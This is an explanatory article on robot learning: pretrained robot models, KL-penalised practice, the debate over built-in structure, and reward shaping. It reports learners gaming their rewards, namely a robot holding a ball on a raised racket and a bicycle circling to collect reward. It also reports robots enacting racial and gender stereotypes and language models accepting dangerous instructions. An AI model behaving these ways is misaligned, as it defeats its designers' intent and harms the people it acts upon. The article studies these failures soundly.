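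*Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which Nvidia varied only the share of human video it used, from 0 to 100%, and measured the results on 72 tasks for a robot with two mechanical hands. Success rose from 64% to 77% in a video simulation and from 50% to 70% on the real robot. Human video clearly helped, but the model could already do half the tasks on the real robot without it. The test also doesn't measure the benefit of pretraining as a whole, because only the amount of human video changed.

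Ai and colleagues tested whether the variety of training data matters apart from its quantity. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of their robot data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. On short tasks that the team had not collected data for, the version without the most varied data did much worse. This agrees with Kaelbling's argument that a general-purpose robot needs experience of many different situations.

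Pretraining can also carry a skill from one robot body to another. Most of the team's laundry data came from small, light two-armed robots, but π0.7 also folded T-shirts in 80% of attempts on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms that had never folded laundry. Ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with these arms succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts. On the small robots, people often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms, the model gripped from straight above, which suited their position better, so it was doing more than replaying the recorded movements.

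A pretrained model often fails when the training data contain only one response to a scene. Physical Intelligence's demonstrators had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so a model could fit the recordings perfectly from the scene alone, ignoring the instruction. When the team reversed the instruction and asked for the dishes in the bin, earlier models mostly still put them in the tub. π0.7 did considerably better. In a second test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite task. It succeeded only when a separate image-generating network supplied pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That network had learned from images on the web, where food moves in both directions.

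Ai and colleagues put success at 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. They say they can't always tell which tasks are unfamiliar. For instance, they collected no robot demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in their human videos and in data from other groups.

Fine finger movements remain difficult. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2. A humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in and 44% at closing a rubbish bag. Two arms with simple grippers scored 89.6% on precise insertion. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread by feel, and images and text contain little information about how to do that. GR00T 2 doesn't use touch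 data, and its developers say it sometimes overlooks a screw that is only half turned.

The companies that built these models also designed and ran the tests. The comparisons between versions of one model are more informative than the headline success rates, because the versions were tested on the same tasks.

### How a pretrained policy shapes later practice

Imitation alone can at best make a robot as good as its demonstrations, so designers often let a pretrained robot practise by reinforcement learning. The pretrained policy then affects what the robot learns, because it determines which actions the robot tries and because designers may penalise the robot for departing from it.

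The first effect can greatly reduce the number of trials a robot needs. In the earlier example of 20 choices in a row, random guessing succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. A pretrained policy that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time succeeds about once in eight, so the robot soon has successes to learn from.

The same effect can keep the robot from finding a better method. Suppose the robot makes 300 attempts at folding a shirt. If the pretrained policy uses a faster fold once in 100 attempts, the robot will have about three examples of it. If it uses the fold once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 97% chance that the fold never occurs, in which case the robot can't learn that it is faster.

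The second effect comes from the objective. Instead of maximising the return alone, the designers subtract a penalty for differing from a reference policy, π_ref, which may be the pretrained one:

$$J(\pi) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \beta\, E\left[D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right], \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$$

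D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, state it in terms of the advantage A(o, a), which is how much more return the robot can expect from action a than from the reference policy's usual behaviour in the same situation:

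$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, e^{A(o,a)/\beta}}{Z(o)}$$

Z(o) is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. For a single decision, the proof takes one line. Solving the formula for A and putting the result into the objective gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,A(o,a) - \beta D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(o) - \beta D(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi})$$

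The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π̂, so π̂ is the best policy. Using the expected return instead of the advantage would give the same policy, because the two differ by an amount that is the same for every action, and dividing by Z removes it. Over a sequence of decisions, changing the policy also changes the value of later situations, so the robot has to re-estimate the advantages as it improves.

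In this invented example, a robot can pick up a cup in four ways. The table shows how often it would use each way after learning with three different penalty strengths.

| Grasp | Pretrained policy | Advantage | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rim | 70% | 0 | 65% | 41% | 10% |
| By the handle | 29% | 1 | 33% | 47% | 31% |
| By the base | 1% | 3 | 2% | 12% | 59% |
| Between two fingers | 0% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

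With a strong penalty, the robot's behavior hardly changes. With a weak one, it mostly uses a grasp that the pretrained policy chose once in a hundred attempts. It never uses the best grasp, because the pretrained policy gave it zero probability.

The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the pretrained policy as the prior and the exponential in place of the probability of the data. But the pull toward the reference policy, like the constant penalty in the cable-routing experiment, doesn't weaken as the robot practises unless the designers reduce β or change the reference.

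Designers accept this drawback because the robot has to estimate the advantages, and its estimates are least reliable for actions it has rarely tried. The advantage of 3 for grasping the base might come from one lucky attempt. A policy with a very low β would switch to that grasp anyway, much as a policy trained in a simulator exploits the simulator's errors.

### Practice with π\*0.6

π\*0.6 is an earlier model from Physical Intelligence that learns from practice as well as from demonstrations. Its training method, called RECAP, reweights the pretrained policy without calculating the exponential. First, the designers train a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. They use its predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and label the action positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The model then trains on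 all the recordings with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, the designers set the label to positive.

Bayes' rule shows what this does:

$$\pi(a \mid o, +) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(+ \mid o, a)}{P(+ \mid o)}$$

An action becomes more likely if it received the positive label more often than the average action did. A single round can multiply its probability by at most 1/P(+ | o). If 40% of the actions in some situation are positive, that limit is 2.5, so a grasp the robot used 1% of the time can rise only to 2.5%. Larger changes need several rounds, or an optional setting that exaggerates the label's effect. As in the penalised objective, an action with a probability of zero stays at zero.

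RECAP's reference policy changes with practice because it is the mixture of behaviour in all the data so far, including the robot's own attempts. But each round of training starts from the pretrained model's weights. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

The team tested the method on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. The robot had learned from demonstrations of each task before it began practising. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a mixed pile of laundry, and cut failures by about half. The success rate reached 90% or more on every task except the mixed laundry, where the team measured only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

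In a smaller experiment on a single fault, the team laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. The original policy presumably succeeded sometimes from this position, which gave the robot correct folds to learn from.

Box assembly was slower to improve. In each round, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 in which an operator could step in. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original rate after the second. Amin and colleagues describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy, since it finds new methods only through random variation in its policy or an operator's corrections. They consider this reasonable when the starting policy is already fairly good. A person also had to judge whether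 each attempt had succeeded. Researchers have begun to use pretrained models for this too, as in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

Two standard reinforcement learning methods the team tried on the same data did much worse than RECAP at folding T-shirts and shorts. One of them, PPO, was unstable unless the team kept each policy update very small, and with that limit it performed poorly. The comparison is weaker evidence for RECAP than it may seem, because the researchers know their own method best. But the other methods benefited from data that RECAP had helped to collect.

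Recordings from this practice later became training data for π0.7, so its prior included what earlier robots had learned by trial and error. Without any practice of its own, π0.7 performed about as well on these tasks as the separate π\*0.6 models that had specialised in them, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour. When Ai and colleagues left all recordings of robots working by themselves out of the training data, π0.7 did worse on every task.

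In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, stresses that developers still have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different tasks. The company released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to partners in November 2026. It tested the model on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100% higher than those of the previous version. Humanoids using the model sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories with 96% success. At that rate, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift would make about 20 mistakes, and Kanishka Rao, a director at the company, expects the last 4% to be difficult.

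The results for π0.7 don't contradict Parada. The model matched the specialists on tasks where it could learn from their recordings, but its success rate was lower on tasks nobody had practised.

### Prejudice and unsafe behaviour

Text and images from the web also contain prejudices, which a robot can inherit. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They gave it blocks with photographs of faces on them and issued 62 commands, such as to put "the doctor" or "the criminal" in a box. The photographs did not show anyone's job or criminal record.

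The robot picked men 8% more often than women overall. It chose Black men as "criminals" and Latino men as "janitors" about 10% more often than white men. When told to pick a doctor, the robot was less likely to pick women than men. In terms of Bayes' rule, the photographs provided no evidence about the answer, so the prior determined the choice. Hundt argued that a well-designed system would have refused the command to pick out a criminal.

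The experiment showed that a stereotype in a pretrained network can affect a robot's physical actions, even if none of the robot's own demonstrations contain it. However, it covered one system, in simulation, with a network that is now several years old, and the task was sorting photographs of strangers, which household robots seldom do.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2025) found similar problems with language models in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They asked the models how a robot should respond in various situations. Some models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". Models also accepted dangerous instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. The researchers assessed the models' written answers, not robots in operation, and newer models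 have since replaced the ones they tested.

Google's latest results suggest that its models have become better at refusing dangerous requests. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company released a set of test prompts that try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that can plan a robot's actions, responded safely 98.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for Google's earlier planning model. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* gives 99.5% and 82% for the same comparison. Both accounts report a large improvement, but Google designed the test, and it measures resistance to dangerous requests rather than discrimination.

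Such refusals can become more important as models get better at following unusual instructions. π0.7 put dishes in the rubbish when told to, even though every demonstration had shown the opposite. Earlier models would often have ignored the instruction and kept the dishes out of the bin. Demonstrators' habits provide less protection against harmful instructions when models are more obedient, so designers have to add a separate check. Google adds one during movement as well as during planning. According to IT之家, Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts its actions while it works to avoid physical dangers, which raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people.

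## How much designers should build in

Roboticists disagree about how much of a robot people should build by hand, and they did so before pretrained models existed. When engineers add a safety check to a pretrained model, they combine a hand-built part with a model that learned nearly everything from data.

### Sutton's argument from history

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for building in very little. Sutton argues that AI research has repeatedly followed the same pattern. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, and this always helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough comes from researchers who instead gave a general method, such as search or learning, far more computation.

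Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but too slowly to notice within one research project. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed therefore see building in knowledge as almost the only way to improve their systems.

He gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later and also learned from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with deep networks, which keep only convolution and a few similar assumptions.

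Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry, because the world is too complex for such ideas to capture. They should build in only methods that let a machine discover such things. On this view, the object lists and symmetries built into many robot networks are mistakes, at least in the long run.

The history gives weaker support for this conclusion in robotics than in games, where more computation directly produces more experience. Speech recordings and photographs were also plentiful by the time researchers needed them to train deep networks. Cheaper computation helps a robot only to the extent that simulation or recorded data can replace its own practice.

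### What Sutton has said since

Sutton's later statements are more moderate about prior knowledge and more critical of pretrained models. In Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he calls the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. In Sequoia Capital's interview with him and his former student, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he sees nothing wrong in principle with starting from prior knowledge and then learning more. But he says of prior knowledge and learning that "in practice they have been enemies", because people who are fond of existing knowledge neglect learning. This complaint is about how researchers behave, so it gives no reason to reject a prior that a robot can revise.

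He and Javed also defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any robot that whatever the robot knows in advance is a rough approximation, and it has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, they object to hand-written simulators. When the interviewer pointed out that self-driving car companies train successfully in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to find and fix each mismatch with reality. He wants the robot to learn its own simulator, which it can correct from experience.

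Sutton told Patel that language models are in some ways a classic case of the bitter lesson. They use enormous computation, but they also depend on human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He also denies that imitating text gives a machine a prior, because a prior is a first guess about the truth, and a machine without a goal has no right answer to check its guess against. That objection doesn't apply to a robot such as π\*0.6, which practises after pretraining and receives a reward that shows whether its first guesses were good.

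### The case for fixed modules

Leslie Kaelbling at first agreed with Sutton. In her 2020 talk, she recalled that her first job in robotics was to make a robot drive down a hallway using poor sonar sensors. For weeks, she changed the program each time the robot crashed. When it finally worked, she realised that she, not the robot, had learned to navigate a hallway, so she turned to reinforcement learning. But by 1995 she had concluded that "a big pile of circuitry" would never learn to be an intelligent agent without a lot of designed structure.

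Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argue that learning without designed structure would take an intractable amount of experience, because three difficulties multiply one another. The first is the variety of objects. The right action depends on an object's shape, weight and material, and on what is around it. Putting a box of sugar in the pantry, for example, may require rearranging a shelf. The second is that many tasks require the robot to look far ahead, for instance by not putting the shopping down in front of the pantry door it will soon have to open. The third is hidden state. A camera can't show a knife in a closed drawer, so the robot has to act on memory and general knowledge as well as the current image.

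Suppose ten objects can each be in any of five places, giving 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible arrangements. A robot could not feasibly learn a separate response to each. If it instead learns how to move one object from one place to another, it has only 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 moves to learn, and it can combine them to get from any arrangement to any other. This reduction depends on the moves being independent. If one object blocks another, the robot also needs a way to work out the order of the moves.

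Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez therefore want engineers to fix a set of modules, including perception, memory, planning and motor control, and to use learning to fill in most of them. The central module is a world model, which predicts what each action will do, and a planner uses it to search for a good sequence of actions. Every action the robot takes provides a training example for the model, and the same model can be used for any goal. If the family moves the tea to another cupboard, the robot has to change only one fact, whereas a policy trained with the tea in its old place might need changes throughout. But planning takes time while the robot is working, so they suggest storing solutions to common problems and planning only in unfamiliar situations.

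They also build in physical objects and three-dimensional space, both of which Sutton says to leave out. But their assumptions can be quite weak. For example, a designer may assume that each action affects only a few things in the room, and have the robot learn which ones from data.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez concede that learning with little built-in structure has worked better in two areas, locomotion and dexterous manipulation. In both, learned policies "substantially outperform" more strongly engineered ones and run fast enough for rapid control. Their design would put such policies in the motor control module.

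Even systems with minimal design contain many human choices, as they point out, and Sutton accepts convolution. Kaelbling said in her talk that nearly everyone had become comfortable with building convolution into a vision system and letting the system learn the details. She wanted to find ten more things like convolution. The two sides therefore disagree about how many such things to build in.

The case for modules rests on argument rather than experiment, and designers can divide a system into the wrong modules. If the perception module outputs where a cup is but not whether it is full, the planner can't learn to carry full cups more carefully. One of the supporting claims has also weakened since March 2025, when Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez wrote that methods with minimal design had not produced broadly capable behaviour outside games. π0.7 has since succeeded in most attempts at unfamiliar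 tasks, though it sometimes needed its separate image-generating network, which is a simple division into modules.

### What infants start with

Defenders of built-in structure often point to children. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed in 2007 that human intelligence rests on a few inborn systems, which psychologists call core knowledge. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) describes four, which deal with objects, actions, number and space. Each has built-in limits as well as abilities. If people start with such knowledge and learn far more efficiently than robots, perhaps robots should start with it too. A robot built to assume that objects persist would not need thousands of examples to learn that a cup covered by a towel is still there.

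One reply is that evolution is itself a learning process, and that it produced an infant's core knowledge by searching over an immense number of lives. On this view, core knowledge shows that a newborn benefits from a good prior, but not that people should write one by hand. A robot could instead inherit a prior that earlier robots had learned. Sutton makes a similar point in both interviews, saying that every child has to learn about the world afresh, while a digital mind could learn once and then serve as the starting point for copies.

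The reply is sound, but it doesn't include a method for carrying out the search. Evolution tested its designs in the real world, whereas engineers would need either a simulator that covers the situations robots will meet or a very large number of robots. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez compare evolution to the stage at which people decide on a robot's basic structure, and they in effect propose to save time by copying some of evolution's results.

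Copying people's built-in knowledge into robots has risks. Kaelbling remarked that people are well suited to their own niche, and a robot's niche may be different. Roy and colleagues would like robots to prefer explanations that agree with physics, but they warn that a realistic physical model may be slow to compute and is likely to be incomplete.

### Learning from a single demonstration

*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for building in structure. Li and Brock built in the assumption that skilled movement mostly follows environmental constraints, features of the surroundings that can guide the hand. For instance, a drawer's runners keep it moving in a straight line and stop it when it is fully open. A robot that pulls gently and follows the drawer doesn't need to know the direction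 or distance in advance.

In one system, a robot arm has a camera and a force sensor at its wrist. A person guides it through the task once. A program then divides the recording into phases at the moments when the gripper opens or closes, the contact force changes sharply, or the hand briefly stops. It assigns each phase to one of four types of movement: through free space, along a surface, in a straight line, or around an axis.

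The type is often ambiguous, because a part that slides in a straight line could be in a groove or on an open tabletop. To find out which, the robot replays the demonstration and pushes the part sideways halfway through the phase. If the part moves sideways, it is on an open surface; otherwise it is in a groove. When the robot later performs the task, it continues each movement until the contact changes. For example, it turns a part until the part drops past a pin, whatever angle that takes.

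The four types are a restriction bias, because the robot has no other way to describe a movement. Within a type, the demonstration supplies only a preference. For straight-line movements, the robot starts with the demonstrated direction and corrects it as the object moves. If the object hardly moves, the robot tries a wider range of directions. Rotations work in a similar way. When Li and Brock gave the robot a rotation axis that was 10 centimetres out of place and tilted by 20 degrees, it still tightened a coffee machine's filter holder in nine of ten trials. A robot that followed a precomputed path failed every time.

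The table gives results on all seven tasks, two of which have two rows each. A correction is an extra demonstration that a person gave after a failure or for a new object. A dash means there was no such test.

| Task | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Three insertion puzzles | 30 of 30 | – |
| Door lock from the demonstration | 20 of 20 | – |
| Second door lock | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
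| Coffee machine | 10 of 10 | – |
| Four latches | – | 39 of 40 |
| Two drawers | 20 of 20 | – |
| Inserting a square-and-circle block | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Inserting an oval block | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Screwing a leg into a table | 9 of 10 | – |

The puzzles show most clearly what the assumption contributes. All three look alike but require different turns, and the robot saw a demonstration of only one. Li and Brock tried five other methods on them. Four learned from camera images, with 30 demonstrations each. None of the four completed any puzzle, although the best two got the part into the board in five and six of ten trials on the demonstrated puzzle. The fifth method lined up the camera with the puzzle and replayed one demonstration. It completed the demonstrated puzzle in nine of ten trials but failed all 20 trials on the other two.

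This comparison is a limited test of built-in structure against data. Li and Brock acknowledge that methods like the ones they tested often need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and thirty is few by that standard. The four methods that learned from images had no force readings, and none was a large pretrained model. Li and Brock ran the comparison only on the puzzles.

The experiments also relied on considerable preparation. The objects carried textured stickers to help the camera, and the fixtures holding them could not move. Li and Brock also adjusted the force limits for each kind of object, from 5 newtons for the locks to 25 for the drawers. The four movement types can't describe writing or drawing, where the shape of the path is the goal, or tasks with soft materials or continuous contact, such as peeling.

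The robot's built-in assumptions about contact held up well, but several of its failures came from its built-in vision system. The second lock looked different from the first and stood higher, so the robot started from the wrong position. A shiny latch caused the only failure in the latch tests. The robot lines up its camera using SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive points in an image. Sutton lists SIFT among the discarded methods, and Li and Brock plan to replace it with learned features.

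### What more data has done for robots

In May 2025, six roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at a conference in Atlanta. *Science Robotics* published a version in August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued that clean physical models stop working outside controlled settings, and that no such model can capture folding laundry. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team collected more demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers previously had to program. The account gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

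Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for models. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Billard said robotics can't take the same path as language and vision because real-world data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly. Animesh Garg wanted to combine the two approaches. Tedrake also expects robots to need both and considers it unsettled which should lead.

Better measurements have appeared since the debate. In *EgoScale* and in Nvidia's controlled test, robots did better with more human video, and π0.7 did better with more varied robot data. All three results come from the models' developers, but each compares versions of one system, so they are fairly good evidence that more data helps.

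Goldberg, who chaired the debate, wrote in August 2025 that online video was unreliable for robot learning because nobody could extract precise three-dimensional movements from it. The newer systems gained from video anyway, though much of their footage came from head-mounted cameras, which show the hands more clearly than most online clips.

Goldberg accepts that Sutton's trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and asks how long that will take. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data, collected in under a year. At that pace, closing a gap of 100,000 years of data would take 100,000 years. The estimate depends heavily on the pace staying constant. Scale AI collected 100,000 hours of data in a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 9,000 years. If the total then doubled annually, it would take about 13. Nobody knows whether robots need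 that much data.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they can collect data. His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines combine learned and hand-designed parts. Together, the machines sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data, although they still drop a package a few times an hour and need human help. Sorting packages is a narrow task, so this data has less of the variety that helped π0.7. Sutton and Goldberg both want robots to learn from their own experience, and hand-designed parts may get the first robots to the point where they can.

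### Where the findings conflict

Much of the evidence on the two sides concerns different tasks. Li and Brock's robot opens locks and fits rigid parts together, but its movement types can't describe folding a shirt. Pretrained models fold shirts well but are weakest at tasks that require delicate contact. Gemini Robotics 2 usually failed to screw in a light bulb, whereas Li and Brock's robot nearly always screwed in a table leg. This comparison isn't fair either, because the objects differed and Gemini Robotics 2 used a five-fingered hand, while Li and Brock's robot used a simple gripper in a prepared workspace.

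Researchers disagree about whether a robot can learn to handle contact from data at all. Li and Brock see "little hope" of it, because tiny differences in how two parts touch can lead to completely different outcomes. They also note that skilled demonstrators avoid the jams and slips a robot needs to learn about. HIL-SERL's perfect scores on inserting memory cards and connectors are evidence against the claim about tiny differences, and its human corrections got around the problem with demonstrations. However, each of its policies learned one task with one set of parts, so the results don't show that a robot could carry the skill over to a new lock or puzzle, which is what Li and Brock's system does best.

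The experimental results are more consistent on Sutton's third step, in which built-in knowledge ends up blocking progress. The tests of symmetry suggest that, as the amount of data grows, built-in structure can stop helping without doing much harm, and that it sometimes keeps helping.

Li and Brock doubt that data alone will ever produce the right assumptions, and point out that people designed both convolutional networks and transformers, the networks behind language models. Sutton agrees that people have supplied the designs so far. He told Patel that when today's networks generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until one did, and that nothing in the training method ensures it. Li and Brock conclude that people should keep designing such assumptions, while Sutton thinks researchers should look for algorithms that find them.

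For a robot that has to work for years, whether it can revise its assumptions may matter more than how many it starts with. Roy and colleagues suggest that a robot is truly autonomous only if it can keep working long enough for almost all its prior assumptions to fail. Li and Brock's robot recovered from a badly misplaced axis because it could revise its estimate, but it could not have handled a task that needed a movement outside its four built-in types.

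## Rewards supplied by the designer

A robot can use experience to correct its forecasts, its model of physics and many of its other assumptions, but it can't correct its reward function in the same way, because it uses the reward to decide which changes are improvements. If the designer has chosen the wrong reward, more practice makes the robot better at a task the designer didn't intend.

### When only success earns a reward

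The simplest reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for anything else. It expresses the designer's goal directly, but a robot that never finishes learns nothing from it. If a robot tries 200 times to catch a ball in a cup and misses every time, an attempt in which the ball grazed the rim earns the same 0 as one in which the arm hardly moved. HIL-SERL used this kind of reward, and it worked because people helped the robot reach its first successes.

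The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add intermediate rewards for getting closer to success. In ball-in-a-cup, the natural reward depends only on whether the ball is in the cup. Kober and colleagues replaced it with a reward based on direction as well as the distance between ball and cup, since distance alone would give a high score to a ball that hits the cup from underneath.

Designers also add terms for things they want to avoid. Hitting a table-tennis ball very hard may win points but shorten the robot's life, and abrupt changes in the motor commands can excite vibrations that simple models of the robot leave out. Each term needs a weight, which determines, for example, how much wear on the arm is acceptable to win a point.

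### How a robot can score well without doing the task

Learning algorithms often exploit a reward function by finding policies that score well without doing what the designer intended. Kober and colleagues give the example of a robot that should paddle a ball so that it bounces to a certain height. If the reward depends on the ball's distance from that height, many locally optimal policies simply raise the racket and keep the ball on it.

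Suppose, for example, that the target is 50 centimetres above the racket's normal height, and the penalty at each moment is the ball's distance from the target in centimetres. Ignoring the string, a bouncing ball's average height is two-thirds of its peak height. Perfect paddling therefore gives an average height of 33 centimetres and an average penalty of 17. A beginner whose bounces reach only 35 centimetres has an average penalty of 27, while holding the ball on a racket raised to 30 centimetres gives a penalty of 20. A robot that has learned to hold the ball up would have to accept a lower score for a while before paddling earned a higher one.

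If the arm could raise the racket to 35 centimetres, holding the ball there would incur a penalty of 15, which is lower than the penalty for perfect paddling. Paddling would then no longer be the best policy, so more practice or a better learning algorithm would not help.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, the bicycle earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

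### Rewards that cancel out around a loop

The same problem can arise with only two places, A and B. Suppose the goal is one step beyond B, reaching it earns 4 points and ends the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 point for every step from A to B to encourage the robot to move toward the goal. Going straight from A to the goal now earns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. But the robot can also return to A without a penalty and collect the bonus again. Moving back and forth forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

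Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, a number for how promising that state is. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose A and the goal have a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 1. The step from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The step back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.9, and the two rewards cancel.

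| Route from A | No shaping | Bonus of 1 for each step to B | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

The proof extends this cancellation to every route. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards over a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

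The robot gains each intermediate state's potential on arrival and loses the same discounted amount on departure, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The first term on the right shrinks to zero as N grows. If attempts end after a limited number of steps, the designer can remove it by giving every final state a potential of zero. The return of every policy then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

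Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that this second proof assumes complete transition dynamics, and list a 1975 paper by Porteus among the forerunners of the idea.

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one, so the designer still has to find a good one. The ideal potential is the return the robot could expect from each state under the best policy, but a designer who already knew those returns would have little need for learning. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a grid, losing 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8,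 and set the potential to minus that number. The agent learned faster with this potential, or with half of it, than with no shaping.

In another test, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on how many of these five subgoals the agent had reached. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, the potential is −36 at the start and −20 after two flags.

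### Shaping as a prior on values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping amounts to a choice of starting values. He used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

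The bracket is the estimate's error, and the learning rate α sets how much of it the learner corrects at once.

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with a second learner that receives none but starts with each estimate raised by the potential of the state. In the example with A and B, suppose the first learner's estimates all start at zero. When it steps from A to B, its error is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.9. The second learner receives no reward for the step, but its estimates at B start at 1, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make the same corrections as long as they have the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by the potential of the state, which is the same for every action there, so both learners rank the actions in the same order.

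A potential is therefore a prior on how valuable each state is, and experience can overwrite it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a starting estimate keeps 12% of its weight after 20 updates and about 0.5% after 50. But the robot updates only the estimates for actions it tries, so a misleading potential can persist in places it avoids. Wiewiora warns that if the estimates start too low, the time a robot needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Every untried action looks attractive if the estimates start too high, and in an environment without randomness this time then grows only polynomially.

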